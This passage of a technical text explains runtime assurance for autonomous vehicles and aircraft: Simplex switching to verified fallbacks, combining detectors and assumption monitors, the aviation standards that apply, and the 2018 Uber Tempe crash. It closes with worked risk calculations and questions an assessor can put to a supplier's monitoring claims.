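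The critics are right about perception, but thresholds with statistical guarantees also rest on assumptions, such as exchangeability. A proof has the practical advantage that engineers can investigate many of its assumptions separately. They can measure braking on a wet test track and time the software on a busy computer. They can also combine the results. If a collision is possible only when at least one assumption *Aᵢ* fails, then

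$$P(\text{collision})\le\sum_i P(A_i\text{ fails})$$

whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose the perception software misses a relevant obstacle on one trip in 10,000, the road has less grip than assumed on one in 100,000, and the computer is too slow on one in a million. The bound is then 1.11 collisions per 10,000 trips, and 90% of it comes from perception. Better proofs about braking could hardly lower that figure, and the engineer would have to estimate the perception error from data.

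## Connecting alarms to a safe response and judging the whole system

An anomaly detector may catch some of the perception errors that no proof about braking can reduce, but the system still has to respond to its alarms. How the engineer connects the alarms to the response determines whether a proven guarantee still holds when the detector misses an error, or whether the whole system misses the error too.

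### The Simplex architecture

In a Simplex architecture, a switch transfers control from the unproven main controller to a fallback that engineers have verified. The fallback's safe region *R* is the set of all states from which it can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the braking car, these are the combinations of speed and distance that leave room to stop.

The switch has to act while the system is still inside *R*. Let Reach(*x*) be the set of states that the system could enter between this check and the next, whatever the main controller does. The main controller may stay in charge only if

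$$\text{Reach}(x)\subseteq R$$

Otherwise the fallback takes over. The car's braking rule, which requires a distance of 36.0 m at 20 m/s, is one example. The same induction proves the general case. Engineers can retrain the main controller without repeating the proof, provided it cannot exceed the limits they used to compute Reach(*x*), such as the car's maximum acceleration.

### Adding a detector without losing the proof

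Suppose the engineer adds an anomaly detector with score *s* and threshold *τ*. The safe way to connect it is

$$\text{switch if}\quad \text{Reach}(x)\not\subseteq R\quad\text{or}\quad s>\tau$$

An alarm can now cause an earlier switch but cannot prevent one. If the detector raises an alarm 60 m from a stationary queue, the car brakes then and stops well short of it. Without an alarm, the proven condition still triggers the brakes at about 36 m, so the proof holds even if the detector misses every anomaly.

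Replacing "or" with "and", so that braking requires both the proven condition and the detector's alarm, removes the guarantee. This change would prevent many of the unnecessary stops that occur because the proven condition allows for the worst case, but a detector that misses 5% of dangerous events would also block the brakes in those events. Relying on the detector alone has the same effect. In either case, the proof shows only that braking would have worked if something had triggered it in time.

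The detector is most useful when an assumption of the proof fails. On the wet road, where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the proven condition triggers braking too late. If the detector recognises the wet surface 60 m from the queue, there is enough room for the 50 m stop. The evidence for this extra protection is the detector's measured performance on wet roads, so a safety claim should state that protection separately from the proof.

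No proven condition can protect a pedestrian the perception software fails to detect. In that case, a learned detector may be the only possible trigger for the safe response, and its miss rate limits how safe anyone can claim the system is.

### What aviation guidance asks for

The standards body ASTM International has written this architecture into an aircraft standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). The standard presents "run-time assurance" as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. The supervised function can be a commercial product that wasn't developed to traditional aerospace standards, but the supervising components must meet design assurance. The standard also covers how to determine the safe boundaries. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues described the revision while it was under way, when the standard's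 title still referred only to unmanned aircraft.

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann explain that the monitor in this scheme is traditional software with its own certification. A neural network that detects anomalies would be hard to certify that way, but it could still supply additional alarms while a conventional monitor guarantees the switch.

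He and Schumann apply the scheme to a system that, like TaxiNet, steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on the wing. The system has two neural networks, one with a small bias on one side of the centreline and the other with substantial errors farther out on the opposite side. If the active network fails a requirement, the monitor checks whether the other can take over, and uses the fallback only if neither is suitable. This keeps the aircraft moving in more situations. He and Schumann call the monitor's approval of the second network assured, but the selection rules come from a statistical analysis of simulated runs, so only the final fallback could have a worst-case guarantee.

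They also require that the switch not cause a jolt that could damage the aircraft, and that control not switch repeatedly between controllers. They avoid the jolt by phasing out the old controller gradually. The proof has to include the time this takes. If a car's handover takes 0.5 s and the brakes do nothing in the meantime, the required distance at 20 m/s grows by about 10 m.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is less prescriptive. According to the objectives He and Schumann list from its 2021 guidance on machine learning, an applicant should determine whether there is enough evidence about how the component learned and how well people can explain its behaviour. If there is not, the applicant should establish a way to reduce the remaining risk. A monitor with a fallback is one possible way.

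For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation. UL 4600 covers the safety case for autonomous products, which is the documented argument that a product is acceptably safe. A supplier who claims conformity with any of these documents should name the edition and the clause that applies to the monitor.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

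ModelPlex checks a proof's assumptions with yes-or-no conditions on the measurements. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose a probabilistic alternative for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The vehicle cannot observe most of the assumptions directly; for example, it has no independent measurement of its true distance from an obstacle. Each monitor therefore estimates the probability that its assumption holds, and the system combines these probabilities into one confidence value for the proof.

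Only some assumptions matter at any moment. The vehicle must always be in a state that the proof covers, move as the model predicts, and measure its position relative to the pipeline accurately enough. If it has detected an obstacle, the obstacle must be real and the measured distance accurate. If it has detected none, there must be no obstacle that it missed. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the conditions about false and missed detections, but the explanation makes the intended version clear.)

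Leaving out irrelevant assumptions prevents unnecessary alarms. Six independent assumptions that each hold with 95% probability give a combined confidence of 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%. When no obstacle is in view, only four of them matter, and the combined confidence is 0.95⁴ ≈ 81%.

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) tested a simpler version in a detailed simulator. A neural network steered the vehicle, which approached the pipeline and had to turn sharply to stay between 10 and 50 m from it. The researchers had proven the system safe under two assumptions.

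The first assumption was that the vehicle's distance and heading were within the range covered by the proof. One monitor tracked many possible positions and calculated the share inside that range. The second assumption was that the vehicle's motion and sensors matched the model. Another monitor compared the model with the last four observations. To violate the assumptions, the researchers started some runs outside the proven range and gave each run a 33% chance of a stuck fin, which limited the vehicle's turning.

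The evaluation used 194 simulations. At 20 moments in each, the methods predicted whether the vehicle would stay within its limits for the next 30 seconds. The table shows how well each method ranked safe moments above unsafe ones, measured by the area under the ROC curve, and the average gap between its stated confidence and the actual share of safe outcomes.

| Method | Area under the curve | Average gap (percentage points) |
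|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.80 | 11 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.66 | 24 |
| Product of the two | 0.82 | 11 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 8 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.92 | 14 |

Multiplying the two confidences was only slightly better than using the state monitor alone. The Bayesian combination ranked the moments much better, but it needs recordings of both monitors together, and it accumulates evidence over time. The 3,880 predictions come from 194 independent runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

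The monitors worked as well as they did partly because the chosen violations were dangerous. When an assumption failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time. In a system where violations are usually harmless, the same method would raise many more false alarms.

Ruchkin and colleagues also proved a lower bound for the product. If the monitors' worst calibration errors are *e₁* and *e₂*, a combined confidence of *c* means that both assumptions hold with probability at least

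$$\max(0,\,c-e_1)\times\max(0,\,c-e_2)$$

This requires several independence conditions. In the experiment, the worst errors averaged 41 and 32 percentage points. A combined confidence of 90% therefore guarantees only 0.49 × 0.58 ≈ 28%, even if those conditions hold.

Penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration made the product more cautious. It then never overstated the chance of safety on average within any confidence band, but the average gap grew from 11 to 31 points. In a second test, with a simulated car climbing a hill, the same adjustment barely helped because one monitor remained overconfident when its confidence was above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety. In a Simplex system, low confidence could trigger the fallback, but high confidence should never override the proven condition.

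A low confidence value also doesn't determine the right response. If a fin is stuck, a fallback that steers with the same fin may fail too. Ruchkin and colleagues leave open how the system should respond and point out that it would have to identify the cause.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected her 5.6 s before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 m away and travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s).

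| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown object | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
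| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it also stopped using her previous positions to predict her path. Those positions, which moved steadily across the road, would have shown where she was going. The car had radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and cameras, but all three fed the same flawed process.

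When the software detected the danger, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked the hazard, calculated an alternative path or waited for the operator to take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

After the delay, the software could brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would avoid the collision completely. Because it would not, the software sounded an alert 0.2 s before the impact and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 s before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

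Based on the recorded speeds, the car was a little over 20 m away when suppression began, and it covered about 19 m during the one-second delay. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 m. Immediate full braking might therefore have stopped the car in time or made the impact very slow.

Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so braking 1.2 s before impact would still have led to a collision at about 35 mph. Braking 2.6 s before impact, when the car was about 50 m away, would have stopped it in about 42 m. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian three seconds before that, which left enough time to stop, but wrong predictions kept the software from braking in time.

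Uber's design relied on the operator as the fallback, and the company had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The operator in the car was streaming a television show on her phone, and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

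Volvo, which built the car, had also equipped it with an independent safety system that provided collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

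After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake even when braking could only reduce the impact. It also restored Volvo's systems and the second operator. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the new software would have started controlled braking more than 4 s before the impact, but this is the company's own estimate for a crash it already knew about.

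### Working out the combined risk

A monitored system can cause harm because the monitor misses a danger or because the fallback fails after a timely alarm. If dangerous events occur at a rate *λ*, the monitor misses a share *m* of them, and the fallback fails in a share *f* of the rest, the rate of harm is

$$h=\lambda\,\big[m+(1-m)f\big]$$

With one dangerous event per 1,000 hours, 5% misses and a fallback that fails 1% of the time,

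$$h=\frac{0.05+0.95\times0.01}{1000}\approx\frac{6}{100{,}000}\text{ per hour}$$

About five of the six harmful events per 100,000 hours come from misses and one from the fallback. A perfect fallback would reduce the total only to 5, whereas halving the misses would reduce it to 3.5. *f* has to be estimated from dangerous situations like those the fallback will face. A braking system that succeeds in 99% of tests on a dry track may fail more often in real emergencies, which are more common in bad weather.

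If the fallback is a person who looks away 34% of the time, and only those moments count as failures, then *f* = 0.34 and the rate of harm rises to 37 per 100,000 hours. A better detector could do little to lower it, because only five of those 37 events come from misses.

False alarms can also cause harm, as they did with the artificial pancreas. One false alarm every ten hours is 10,000 in 100,000 hours. If each one triggers an unnecessary stop, and one such stop in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision, false alarms add ten collisions, more than the six harmful events from real danger.

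### Two detectors with a shared weakness

Engineers often add a second detector to reduce misses. If each detector misses 5% of dangerous events and the misses are independent, both miss only 0.05² = 0.25% of them. With the same fallback, the rate of harm falls from 6 to about 1.2 per 100,000 hours.

Now suppose that half of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as low sun blinding a camera that both use. This cause is present in 2.5% of dangerous events and makes both detectors miss. In the remaining 97.5%, each misses independently with a probability *q*, where

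$$0.025+0.975\,q=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q\approx0.0256$$

The chance that both miss is then

$$0.025+0.975\,q^2\approx0.026$$

or 2.6%, ten times the figure for independent detectors. The rate of harm is 3.5 per 100,000 hours instead of 1.2. Making the detectors better at everything except low sun would barely help, because the shared cause accounts for almost all the joint misses.

Testing each detector separately cannot show whether they tend to miss the same events, because each has a 5% miss rate either way. The engineer has to run both on the same dangerous events and count how often both miss. By the 3/*n* rule, the engineer needs 1,200 independent dangerous events without a joint miss to show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 0.25%.

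When a proof depends on all of its assumptions holding, multiplying their probabilities is too pessimistic if they share a cause of failure. For example, if two assumptions each hold 95% of the time and always fail together, both hold 95% of the time, but multiplying gives about 90%. For backups that share a cause of failure, where safety requires only that at least one works, multiplying their failure probabilities is too optimistic.

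### Questions for an assessor

Suppose a supplier claims, with 95% confidence, that a monitor detects at least 99% of hazards. An assessor can examine the claim by asking these questions in order:

1. Which error does the figure limit? It should be the share of dangerous events without a timely alarm. A limit on false alarms or on errors per reading is a different claim. A supplier may also call a monitor correct by construction. In *Specifying Monitors for autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, this means that somebody has proven the translation from the written requirement to the monitor's code. The requirement itself may still be wrong or incomplete.

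2. Over what population does it hold? The answer should describe the events, how the supplier selected them and how many were independent. It should also give separate results for important groups, such as events at night. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. That sounds like extensive evidence, but the relevant number is how many of those trips involved someone crossing in the dark away from a crosswalk.

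3. Under which assumptions? Each should have a number where possible, such as a minimum braking deceleration, a maximum sensor error or a maximum shift from the recorded data. The supplier should also show how the result changes if the number is wrong. If the system depends on an attentive operator, attention is an assumption too.

4. Who checks those assumptions in operation? The answer should name a component or a person for each one and say how often the check takes place. Software can monitor its own computing time, but somebody has to inspect the tyres. Hodge and colleagues recommend that the system keep logging violations that would invalidate the safety case, because its environment will change after deployment. If nobody can check an assumption, the supplier should estimate how often it fails and include that in the combined risk.

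5. What follows an alarm? The supplier should state how long the response takes, how often it succeeds in real danger, how much harm it causes after a false alarm and when the main controller may take over again. Hodge and colleagues add that the plan should include assessing the effect of an alert and correcting its cause. If the response depends on a person, the supplier also needs evidence of how much warning that person gets and how often they are ready to act.
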